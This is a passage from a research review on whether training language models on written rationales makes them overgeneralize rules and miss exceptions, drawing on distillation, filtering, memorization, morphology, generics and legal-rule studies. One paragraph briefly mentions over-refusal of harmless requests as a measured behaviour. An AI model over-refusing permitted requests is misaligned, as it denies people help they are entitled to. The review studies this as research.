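In Doi and colleagues' experiments, training models to name the most influential word lowered accuracy at sorting news by topic from 75.0% to 53.2% in the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% in the larger one. They write that performance on the classification tasks did not change significantly, but with about 5,000 test items, chance can't account for drops that large. The larger model's accuracy on sentence inference also fell, from 81.4% to 65.3%, while both models improved at judging sentiment. Other explanation formats, such as rewriting the sentence so that the answer would change, mostly reduced accuracy less.

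Learning to explain therefore changed the models' answers considerably, even though the training never penalized a wrong answer. Doi and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unknown whether the changes involved overgeneralization. There is some reason to suspect they did, because naming a single decisive word teaches a model to connect "hate" with a negative judgment, and a post such as "I'd hate to miss this" is an exception. Comparing accuracy on posts where the strongest word suggests the correct judgment with accuracy on posts where it suggests the wrong one would show whether the models overgeneralized.

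Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to predict how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint suggesting an answer, were removed. They expected the model's behavior to shift and measured the shift. They also penalized the model for departing from its original behavior. In one series of runs with this penalty, the model kept its original answers, both with and without the hint, on only about 80% of the questions. Without the penalty, its behavior drifted further.

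When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model trained with the penalty gave the one that matched its new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. This is encouraging for anyone who wants accurate reports, but it doesn't show how the behavior drifted. The refusal task is relevant to over-refusal because it included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But the main measure was agreement with the earlier model, which falls whether a model starts refusing more harmless requests or fewer.

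Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closest to studying exceptions, though that wasn't their aim. They built an automated system that looks for odd behavior in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was given a short function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which normally mark the ends of a range, but this function didn't use them that way. Given 10 and 2, it returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma applied the usual convention and answered 2 to 9. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, and in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

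Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their behavior. The models got better at this, including on kinds of prompts the training had not covered. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behavior gave weaker and mixed results.

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts its own behavior, not whether the behavior improves. A researcher could test for improvement with existing functions, some with names that fit the code and some with names that don't, by comparing the model's accuracy on each kind before and after training.

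## Fine-tuning and distillation on written reasoning

When the rationale comes before the answer, its effect depends heavily on the task. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 20,000 examples of each of 18 tasks, once with rationales from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and once with only the answers. They tested each model by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the most common one.

### Large gains in mathematics and losses on most language tasks

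Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics sets and also helped on two sets of school science questions. Accuracy fell on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhu and colleagues show most of these results in a chart and give exact figures for three tasks, for which they also searched for the best learning rate and number of passes over the data.

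| Task | Change in accuracy with rationales | Change with the best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +50.9 points | +50.9 points |
| Review sentiment (CR) | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Matching questions (QQP) | −9.2 | −4.7 |

The loss on review sentiment is small enough to be due to chance. The loss on matching questions is larger, but better training settings cut it by about half.

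The overall pattern held up well when Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six of the tasks with Qwen-7B, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and the larger LLaMA-2-13B. They also tried rationales from two stronger teachers, prompts written by other people, and training on several tasks at once. Rationales still hurt some tasks each time. All the students were small models from 2023, so the results may not hold for larger or newer models.

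To check whether the extra text alone lowered accuracy, the researchers replaced the rationales in three tasks with meaningless filler tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of label-only training, so the content of the rationales caused the drop.

They then examined 100 questions that the label-only model got right and the rationale-trained model got wrong. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and restated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two cases, so the model had generally followed its reasoning to a wrong answer.

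One of the examples looks like overgeneralization, although that isn't one of these categories. A news item reported that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The model reasoned that the story was about a company's decisions and answered "business", but the correct label was "science and technology". Stories about company decisions are usually business stories, and this dataset made an exception for a technology firm. A label-only model can learn such a convention from thousands of examples without being able to justify it, while a model that reasons from the ordinary meaning of "business" may fail to follow it. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 errors were of this kind, and because they looked only at questions the label-only model got right, their sample leaves out any mistakes that rationales prevented.

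### Is difficulty the reason?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty: rationales help with hard tasks and distract models from easy ones. As one measure of difficulty, they used the accuracy of the label-only model, *A*, written as a fraction. The line they fitted is

$$\text{change in accuracy} = 0.673 - 0.803\,A$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before 0.803, but that would predict large gains on every task, and the paper's chart slopes downward.) The line predicts a gain of 51 points for a task on which label-only training reaches 20%, and a loss of 5 points for one on which it reaches 90%. The break-even point is about 84%.

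The correlation is strong, at 0.93, but part of it would appear whatever caused the changes in accuracy. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points but can lose far more, so changes in accuracy tend to be negatively related to starting accuracy. Another measure of difficulty, the length of the rationales that LLaMA-2 wrote before fine-tuning, correlated less strongly, at 0.71. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales showed no correlation, and the researchers suspect that GPT-3.5's own training distorted the lengths.

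The type of task may matter more than its difficulty. A mathematics problem breaks down into steps that recur in other problems, and a model that has learned the steps can combine them in new ways. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a version of this for models that apply one learned step predictor repeatedly. Such a model's expected loss on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of its expected losses on the steps, and the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. In their experiments, only models trained with written steps could solve longer problems than those they were trained on. Deciding whether two questions mean the same thing has no such reusable steps, so a model has less to learn from a written rationale.

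### Confidence as well as accuracy

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They defined the model's confidence as the share of the ten samples that agreed with the chosen answer. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions and gets 40% right, its calibration error on that group is 50 percentage points.

Training with rationales gave better calibration than label-only training on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks that improved most (the four mathematics sets and the harder science set), the average calibration error was 50.6 points after label-only training and 5.9 after training with rationales. The untrained model's error was 12.2 when it answered directly.

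Better accuracy explains much of this. If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, its confidence is 100% and its calibration error equals its error rate. Each point of accuracy it gains therefore removes a point of calibration error. Repetition may also have made the label-only models overconfident. ASDiv, one of the mathematics sets, has only 2,305 problems, so a training set of 20,000 examples repeats each one about nine times. If the label-only model was trained on the same rows, its copies of each problem were identical, while the other model's copies had differently worded rationales.

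Good calibration would be useful for exceptions, because if a model applied the rule in only six samples out of ten, the split would indicate some doubt. But the researchers report calibration for whole tasks, and a model can be well calibrated overall while being confidently wrong on the few exceptions.

### Training with rationales but answering directly

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested rationale-trained models with direct answering, which Zhu and colleagues didn't do. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language task and had a commercial model, given the correct answers, write about 250,000 rationales. The models they trained were Qwen1.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

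The researchers compared several ways of using the rationales. One put the rationale before the answer in the same text, and another put it after. Two others split each example in two, so that the model learned to answer the question and to write the rationale separately. The "mixed" version averaged the loss over all the tokens, so the long rationales dominated it. The "aligned" version averaged the loss separately for answers and rationales, and training minimized the sum of the two averages. The table gives average scores on five tasks that the models had trained on.

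| Training | Test | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Direct answer | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale before answer | Reasoning first | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rationale after answer | Direct answer | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Mixed | Direct answer | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Aligned | Direct answer | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| Aligned | Reasoning first | 65.5 | 81.8 | 88.1 |

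The last two rows test the same trained models with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning first lowered the smallest model's score by 11.5 points and the largest model's by 3.7. The weights were the same in both tests, so much of the harm in this kind of experiment comes from the reasoning at test time. Annotators looked at 400 questions that the 7-billion-parameter model got right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first. They attributed most of the errors to misreading part of the text, not to faulty logic. Reasoning led the model to discuss the whole passage when a small part was enough to answer the question, which gave it more chances to misread something.

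Shi and colleagues also tested models on one kind of task after training them on all the others. They compared aligned training with label-only training, and all models answered directly. Aligned training did better in every case. Averaged over four unseen tasks, its advantage was 8.1 points for the smallest model, 4.2 for the 1.8-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small advantage at 7 billion parameters is uncertain.

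This result agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings where the two studies overlap, although they seem to conflict. In both studies, models that trained on rationale-first examples and then reasoned before answering did worse on most language tasks than models trained only on labels. The gains on unseen tasks appeared in models that answered directly.

Putting the rationale after the answer instead of before it recovered 3 to 7 points in the table above, but the models still scored below label-only training. Giving the answers more weight in the loss recovered the rest. The mixed and aligned versions used the same answers and rationales and differed mainly in how they averaged the losses, but the aligned version scored higher at all three sizes. This is evidence that long rationales can dilute the training on answers, which is a different problem from overgeneralization.

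Aligned training resembles an earlier method from *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023), which trained small T5 models to give an answer when the input began with one tag and a rationale when it began with another. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM generated the rationales. On a difficult sentence-inference set, a student with 220 million parameters scored 43.6% after label-only training, 43.5% when it learned to write the rationale and answer as one text, and 49.6% when it learned them as separate tasks. On commonsense questions, the scores were 62.2%, 61.4% and 63.3%. The rationales improved scores only when the student learned them as a separate task, so a test of the joint format alone would have missed this benefit.

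### What a student learns from a scrambled rationale

Wadhwa and colleagues got better results when they put the answer before the rationale. They trained three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of commonsense and science questions, with rationales from Mistral-7B. They also shuffled the words within each rationale. The averages below cover all three models and all three question sets.

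| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 64.9% |
| Rationale before answer | 69.9% |
| Rationale after answer | 73.2% |
| Scrambled rationale before answer | 32.7% |
| Scrambled rationale after answer | 72.0% |

Scrambling the rationale did almost no harm when it came after the answer, but ruined performance when it came before, because the model then had to write nonsense and base its answer on it. Training on just 15 important words, out of an average rationale of about 36 tokens, worked as well as training on the whole text. The researchers chose these words by measuring how strongly each one influenced a trained model's answer. Words that were merely similar in meaning to the answer did not help.

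In Ross and colleagues' experiments, rationales stopped helping when each example came with another example's rationale. Together, these results suggest that a student model learns mostly from which words appear with which example, and much less from the rationale's argument. For example, one question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. The words "strength", "throw" and "faster", whatever their order, link bodybuilders to fast throwing.

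Wadhwa and colleagues' questions didn't depend on rules with exceptions, and scrambling the words might do more damage to training on those. For example, a museum might be "closed on Mondays unless it is a holiday". The scrambled words "Monday", "holiday" and "open" could still teach a model that museums open on holidays, but the model also needs to learn how the condition relates to the rule, and word order carries much of that relation.

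It is unclear why putting the answer before the rationale beat label-only training in their experiments but did worse than it in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps commonsense rationales contain facts that help answer other questions, while a rationale about a writer's stance mostly repeats the passage.

Explanations can also help by making a model less likely to memorize its training data. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Adding explanations to the ratings lowered the loss on test ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. Some kinds of random word sequences also helped, provided they used words from the real explanations. Unlike models trained with explanations, models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the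 data, so their test loss rose while they continued to fit the training ratings.

The lower test loss may overstate the benefit. Test loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it can fall when a model becomes less overconfident, even if the model gets no more ratings right. The ratings also came from language models, so there were few reliable exceptions to learn. If extra text does discourage memorizing, it could make it harder to learn exceptions that a model can only memorize, like the colors in the vehicle task.

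### How a filter removes exceptions

A filter that keeps only rationales with correct answers, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, can remove a large share of the exceptions even when the teacher gets ten tries at each question.

As an illustration, suppose a dataset has 800 regular questions and 200 exceptions. On each try, the teacher gets a regular question right 95% of the time and an exception right 5% of the time. The chance that it gets an exception right at least once in ten tries is

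$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

| Procedure | Regular rationales | Exception rationales | Share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct rationale for every question | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Up to 10 tries, keeping one correct rationale | 800 | 80 | 9% |
| Up to 100 tries, keeping one correct rationale | 800 | 199 | 20% |
| 10 tries, keeping every correct rationale | 7,600 | 100 | 1.3% |

With ten tries, the share of exceptions falls from 20% to about 9%. If the developer keeps every correct rationale, as some do to get more data, the share falls to 1.3%. This is because each regular question yields 9.5 correct rationales on average, and each exception yields 0.5. A student trained on that set could ignore exceptions simply because it had seen so few.

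Real filters have effects of this size. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a widely used set of synthetic mathematics solutions and found that filtering had removed more than half of the hardest questions. Those questions were the largest group in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. Hard mathematics problems aren't exceptions to a rule, but filtering affects both in the same way because it depends only on how often the teacher succeeds.

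Liang and colleagues' theory includes a penalty for this sort of mismatch. Their basic result assumes that each step in training comes from the same distribution as in the final task. When it doesn't, the upper bound on expected loss grows by an amount that depends on how differently a model could perform on the two distributions. A filter that removes exceptions creates such a mismatch, but a higher bound doesn't prove that the student will do worse.

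One remedy is to allow more tries. *DART-Math* also found that, with enough tries, models could produce a correct answer to more than 99% of the questions in a mathematics test set. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that gives each problem two tries, then ten more if both fail, and a hundred more if those fail too. In the illustration, this schedule would restore nearly all the exceptions.

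Some developers keep wrong rationales in the training data. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model trained on all 1,000 collected solutions scored 50.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for one trained only on the 421 correct ones. But the gap is only two questions on a 30-question test, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared balanced subsets and found that the two approaches scored almost the same overall (32.5% and 32.3% on that competition). Correct-only data did better on easy problems, and mixed data did slightly better on hard ones.

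This remedy would probably backfire with exceptions. A failed mathematics solution may contain many sound steps before its mistake, but a teacher that fails on an exception has probably applied the rule. In the illustration, an unfiltered set with one attempt per question would contain the rule's answer for 190 of the 200 exceptions, and a student trained on it would learn to treat them as ordinary cases.

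### Showing the teacher the answer

Another way to keep hard questions is to give the model the answer and ask for an explanation. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a training loop. The model first tries to answer every question with a rationale. For questions it gets wrong, the researchers give it the correct answer and have it try again to write a rationale that leads there. They then fine-tune the original model on all the rationales that reached the correct answer, leaving out the hint, and repeat the process with the improved model.

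They tested this with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on commonsense questions with five possible answers.

| Training | Share of training questions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100% | 60.0% |
| Correct rationales, no hints | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Correct rationales, with hints | 86.7% | 72.5% |

Hints brought back more than half of the lost questions and raised accuracy. Even without hints, the model did better than a label-only model trained on every question, so it made a large overall gain despite losing nearly a third of the data. The missing data could still have hurt accuracy on the kinds of questions that the filter removed, which Zelikman and colleagues didn't test separately.

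Hints helped much less with school mathematics. They raised the share of questions the model trained on from 25.0% to 28.7%, and accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hinted rationales made up only 0.5 percentage points of the 28.7%. A weak model often can't work out a solution even when given the answer.

For exceptions, the main concern is the quality of the hinted rationale. A teacher asked to explain why a museum is open on Easter Monday might write that museums usually open on weekdays. That rationale reaches the correct answer and passes the filter, but it contradicts the rule and would mislead the student about ordinary Mondays. *ReMedi* (2026), which uses hints to train a model for medical predictions, discards rationales that mention the hint. This removes explicit references to the given answer but not invented reasons.

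Giving the teacher extra tries has a similar weakness. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks that are easy to get right by guessing, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor rationales. A teacher that guesses between "open" and "closed" has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so nearly every exception passes the filter, often with a bad explanation. When the researchers made the model's output more random for variety, the model reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on that output got worse.

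A filter can thus remove exceptions because the teacher is overconfident in the rule, or keep them with poor rationales because the teacher is guessing. Both problems come from how developers produce the data. To test whether explanations themselves cause overgeneralization, a researcher would have to train the label-only model on exactly the questions that passed the filter and check that the rationales for exceptions give the real reason.

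### Learning answers that break a rule

Some exceptions have no reason, and a model can only memorize them. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how small networks do this. They trained a four-layer network from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the sums random wrong answers. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training data might give 7143. The network answered without writing any reasoning. The researchers looked mainly at the first digit of its answers.

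The network learned addition first. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the true answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After about step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong answers. By the end, it reproduced almost all of them while still getting nearly all new sums right. A network that answered questions about relations between invented people went through the same two stages. The results were similar when 2% or 10% of the answers were wrong.

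Stopping the training at step 4,000 would have left an exception gap of nearly 100 points, but the gap almost disappeared with further training. Similarly, in the early charity experiment, the harm from explaining shrank with practice. Du and colleagues point out, however, that some networks learn in a different order, memorizing their training data first and learning the rule much later.

The networks also kept computing the true answer to sums for which they had memorized a wrong one. Researchers decoded the true answer from the network's second layer for about half of these sums, and the memorized answer for about a tenth. At the next layer, the memorized answer had replaced the true one for almost all of them. In the network that answered questions about people, removing the intermediate result needed for the true answer also made the memorized wrong answer less likely. The networks had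 stored their exceptions as adjustments to the rule, much as the rule-plus-exception model describes for people.

Written reasoning could make such exceptions harder to learn. If the rationale for 3012 + 2473 adds the digits correctly, it reaches 5485, and the model must learn to answer 7143 anyway. If the rationale uses false arithmetic to reach 7143, the model is trained on a mistake that may spread to other sums. Label-only training avoids both problems because the network never has to write the steps.

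*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) gives some support to the second worry. It covers models that learned to answer two-step questions by writing out the intermediate result. Errors in less than 20% of the training examples had almost no effect. Errors in both steps did much more damage than errors in the final step alone, and when more than 20% of examples had errors in both steps, the models nearly lost the ability to handle new cases. But corrupting both steps also adds more errors in total, so it isn't certain that false reasoning is worse than a false answer.

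Random errors are also a poor stand-in for exceptions that follow from a condition, such as a holiday opening, because a rationale could help a model learn the condition.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of exceptions in the training data while training the same model with and without rationales. Ludan and colleagues came closest by varying the number of counterexamples to a planted cue, but the cue was irrelevant to the task, so a good model should have ignored it entirely. The two-step experiment varied the share of errors, not of true exceptions. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) uses requests that call for an exception to a policy and compares fine-tuning on yes-or-no decisions with fine-tuning on full explanations, but it doesn't vary how common the exceptions are.

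The experiment wouldn't be expensive. A researcher could write questions about an invented rule, make 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of them exceptions, and train one small model on the answers alone and another on the same answers with rationales. Some rationales for the exceptions should explain when the exception applies, and others should give no usable reason. Testing each model several times during training, with and without reasoning, would show whether rationales prevent a model from learning exceptions or only slow the learning.

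## Irregular words, general statements and statutes

Language and law already contain many rules with exceptions, so researchers can test models without inventing new ones. They have used irregular word forms, general statements such as "birds fly", and statutes. Most of these tests use models that were not trained on explanations of the exceptions, but some compare the same model with and without reasoning.

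### Why children say "goed"

*On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018) describes how English-speaking children first say "went", then switch to "goed" when they notice that most past tenses end in "-ed", and later return to "went". Linguists call the middle stage overregularization. But according to *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021), children overregularize past tenses and plurals less than 10% of the time, even at their worst.

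The linguist Charles Yang proposed the Tolerance Principle in 2016 to predict how many exceptions a rule can have before learners stop applying it to new words. If *N* different words fall under the rule, the limit is

$$\frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For 10 words the limit is about 4.3, so a rule can have four exceptions but not five. For 1,000 words the limit is about 145. The share of exceptions that learners can tolerate therefore falls from 43% to 14% as the vocabulary grows.

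Yang derives the formula from an argument about speed. He assumes that a speaker checks the list of exceptions before applying the rule, so each exception delays every regular word. The alternative is to memorize all the words and search through them, starting with the most common. If the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, that search takes roughly *N*/ln *N* steps on average. The rule saves time only while the list of exceptions is shorter than that. Learners who find too many exceptions can look for narrower rules. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) gives the example of German plurals. No single ending covers enough nouns, so a learner has to divide the nouns by gender and sound.

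Some evidence from infants fits the formula well. For 16 sentences the limit is 5.77 exceptions, and a 2023 study by Shi and Emond found that 14-month-olds learned a word-order rule from 16 sentences with five exceptions but not with six. Friedman, Harnad and Shi looked for the same threshold in a small language model called BabyBERTa in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026). They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of three made-up words followed by the same words in a different order. Regular sentences had the order ABC-BAC, and exceptions had ABC-ACB.

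The models' accuracy did not drop significantly at the threshold in any of six tests, and they often did well with far more exceptions than the formula allows. Repetition also mattered, although Yang's principle depends only on the number of distinct items. Models that saw each sentence four times learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, while those that saw each sentence ten times showed some learning from 2,000.

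However, the test only required models to prefer the regular order to one that never appeared in training, so a model that had learned the regular and exceptional orders equally well would have passed. The results are good evidence that these models learn gradually, but they provide little evidence about whether the models would apply the rule to an exception.

### Rules or remembered words

Language models can learn exceptions from ordinary text without explanations. For example, English speakers accept "The vacation lasted five days" but not its passive form, "Five days was lasted by the vacation". *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Leong and Linzen, 2023) found that GPT-2's probabilities for passive sentences with various verbs closely matched people's judgments.

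It is harder to tell whether models overregularize, because a model that writes "thinked" may just be copying a mistake from its training text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) checked 92 irregular English verbs and found the regularized form of every one in GPT-2's training text.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using invented adjectives in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They tested whether GPT-J would turn each one into a noun with "-ity" or "-ness". Real adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler programs trained on the same words. One worked out rules, and the other chose by similarity to stored words, as in the exemplar models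 of human category learning.

Both programs matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings. On "-ous", the similarity program matched GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the best version of the rule program matched it 65.7% of the time. On "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, which is not a significant difference. The more persuasive evidence is that GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were common in its training data, even with an ending as regular as "-ish". If it applied a rule to "selfish", the frequency of "selfishness" shouldn't matter. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for these words, though it could also have memorized common words while keeping a rule for new ones.

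If models rely on similarity between words, they may get an exception wrong because it is rare and resembles many regular words, not because they prefer broad rules. They can also make the opposite mistake of extending an irregular pattern to a word that should be regular. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that both people and models sometimes gave the invented word "sungus" the plural "sungi".

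Models also seem to generalize from different evidence than people do. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people rely on how many different words follow a pattern, while models are influenced by how often each word occurs. They asked 22 English speakers to choose nouns for adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous". GPT-4 matched the majority's choice for only 44% of the "-ive" adjectives and 40% of the "-ous" ones, which is worse than guessing.

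Some exceptions cause far more errors than others. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), neural networks learned Japanese past tenses. One type of irregular verb made up less than 1% of the data but produced 30–43% of the remaining errors. Removing only that type improved performance on new verbs more than removing all the irregular verbs did. An experiment on explanations could therefore get different results depending on which exceptions it included.

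None of these studies trained a model on explanations of word forms, and it isn't obvious what such explanations would contain. Most speakers could explain "went" only by saying that "go" is irregular, which adds nothing to the answer. Explanations for regular verbs, however, would repeat the "-ed" rule thousands of times. Irregular verbs would therefore be a good place to test whether explanations make models overgeneralize.

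### Why penguins don't refute "birds fly"

"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". Penguins make "all birds fly" false, but "birds fly" allows for exceptions. It doesn't simply mean that most birds fly, either. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) points out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are, while "ducks lay eggs" is true even though only some ducks do.

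Generics support defeasible reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that the premises of a good defeasible argument support its conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can overturn the conclusion. If Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, and to withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A reasoner can make opposite mistakes here, either overgeneralizing by insisting that the penguin flies or deciding that "birds fly" must be false.

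In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested for the second mistake. After a model accepted a generic, they told it about an exception and asked again whether the generic was true. Agreement fell significantly in all seven models. On abstract statements such as "birds have property P", four of the models stopped agreeing altogether.

The researchers describe this as similar to human reasoning, but that conflicts with their own account, in which people keep believing "birds fly" despite exceptions and only a reasoner who follows classical logic gives it up. The models also agreed less often with the general statements after seeing supporting examples, such as "owls fly", or irrelevant ones. Only OpenHermes, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept agreeing with most of the abstract statements after both kinds of example and changed its answer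 after exceptions. For the other models, much of the apparent effect of exceptions may have been general instability. Asking the models to think step by step gave similar results.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite that study and a 2024 study by Emily Allaway and colleagues as evidence that models' reasoning with generics is partly defeasible. Their own, larger experiment tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference. In one pattern, birds fly, penguins don't, and Tweety is a penguin, so the model should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. In another, heavy blocks are on the table and block A is an exception, but it is still reasonable to conclude that heavy block B is on the table. The models answered yes or no, either directly or after a chain of thought. The table shows some of the models' accuracy on the 15 less controversial patterns.

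| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | 36.6% |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken report that a chain of thought lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 points in the models that scored above 75% without it. This average overstates how general the harm was, because three older models (Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2) lost 33 to 42 points each. The others lost an average of 5.6 points. Selecting only models that did well without a chain of thought also makes finding a loss more likely, because they had more room to fall. Across all 28 models, the average loss is 3.9 points.

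The kinds of mistakes matter more here than average accuracy. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read incorrect responses from three models and found that the models sometimes treated a generic as if it meant "all", so that any exception counted against it. Sometimes the models required logical proof, or rejected a generic because it might not hold often enough. These mistakes make a model apply rules to ordinary cases too rarely, which is the opposite of overgeneralization. The correct answer for most of the patterns is "yes", so a model that became more cautious would lose accuracy overall even if it handled exceptions perfectly.

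The answer key is also debatable. In one item, the experts judged that "adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" defeasibly imply that Mary isn't an adult. Many people would hesitate to agree, and a model that takes into account how many adults don't drive will probably answer that it doesn't follow.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when an exception appears

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested more directly whether models take exceptions into account. Their program generates conversations about invented categories, so models can't rely on what they know about real ones, such as birds. Each conversation starts with some general rules and a conclusion, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, they ask the model whether the conclusion still holds.

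The researchers took cases where the model already accepted the conclusion and compared its accuracy when a new fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when a new fact defeated it. This difference is much like the exception gap.

On conversations about default rules, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points with thinking off and 1 point with thinking on. On conversations about categories that inherit properties from broader ones, as penguins do from birds, thinking reduced the gap from 30 points to 7. These comparisons within one model are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models ignore exceptions.

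Reasoning isn't always enough, though. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 67 points on default rules. In 95.4% of cases it correctly identified that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20.3%. The reasoning models Jang and colleagues tested similarly identified the unusual condition in a puzzle but still gave the usual solution.

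A chain of thought hurt most of the better models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's experiment, but thinking helped Qwen3-32B. Both results would make sense if reasoning makes models quicker to give up a general rule, which would help when an exception has just appeared and hurt when the rule should stand. The models and methods differ too much to be sure, because the older models reasoned only when prompted to, while Qwen3-32B's developers had trained it to think.

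### Overstated scientific findings

A related mistake is to turn a limited finding into a general statement. If a drug reduced pain in a trial of 40 adults under 50, "the drug reduces pain" leaves out details that would help a reader anticipate exceptions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases.

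Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. Training on reasoning became more common over the same period, but it may not be the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Testing this would require comparing one model's summaries before and after training on explanations.

### A rule, an exception and an exception to the exception

Unlike "birds fly", a statute usually states its exceptions, but the logic is similar. *LOGicalThought* (2025) describes a system that translates text into formal rules, some of which can override others. The system can give a rule about penguins priority over one about birds, and it handles "unless" clauses in tax law the same way. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) explains that statutes with exceptions are awkward to write in ordinary logic programming, because new facts can never remove a conclusion that already follows.

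Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, use an invented law about spacecraft crews. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's license. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. Write *A* for having the hours and license, *B* for being 60 or over, *C* for an orbital mission and *D* for having 1,000 hours. A person meets the requirement if

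$$A \lor (B \land \neg C) \lor D$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A 62-year-old with 300 hours and no license can therefore join a suborbital mission but not an orbital one. With 1,000 hours, the same person could join either.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases about this law right, and GPT-5.4 got all of them. In all seven of its mistakes, Claude rejected people who qualified, and it repeated these mistakes in all 70 further attempts. It often seemed to treat the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. This looks like overgeneralization, since Claude kept applying the basic requirement to people the law exempts. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reasoning, so Claude was in effect answering directly.

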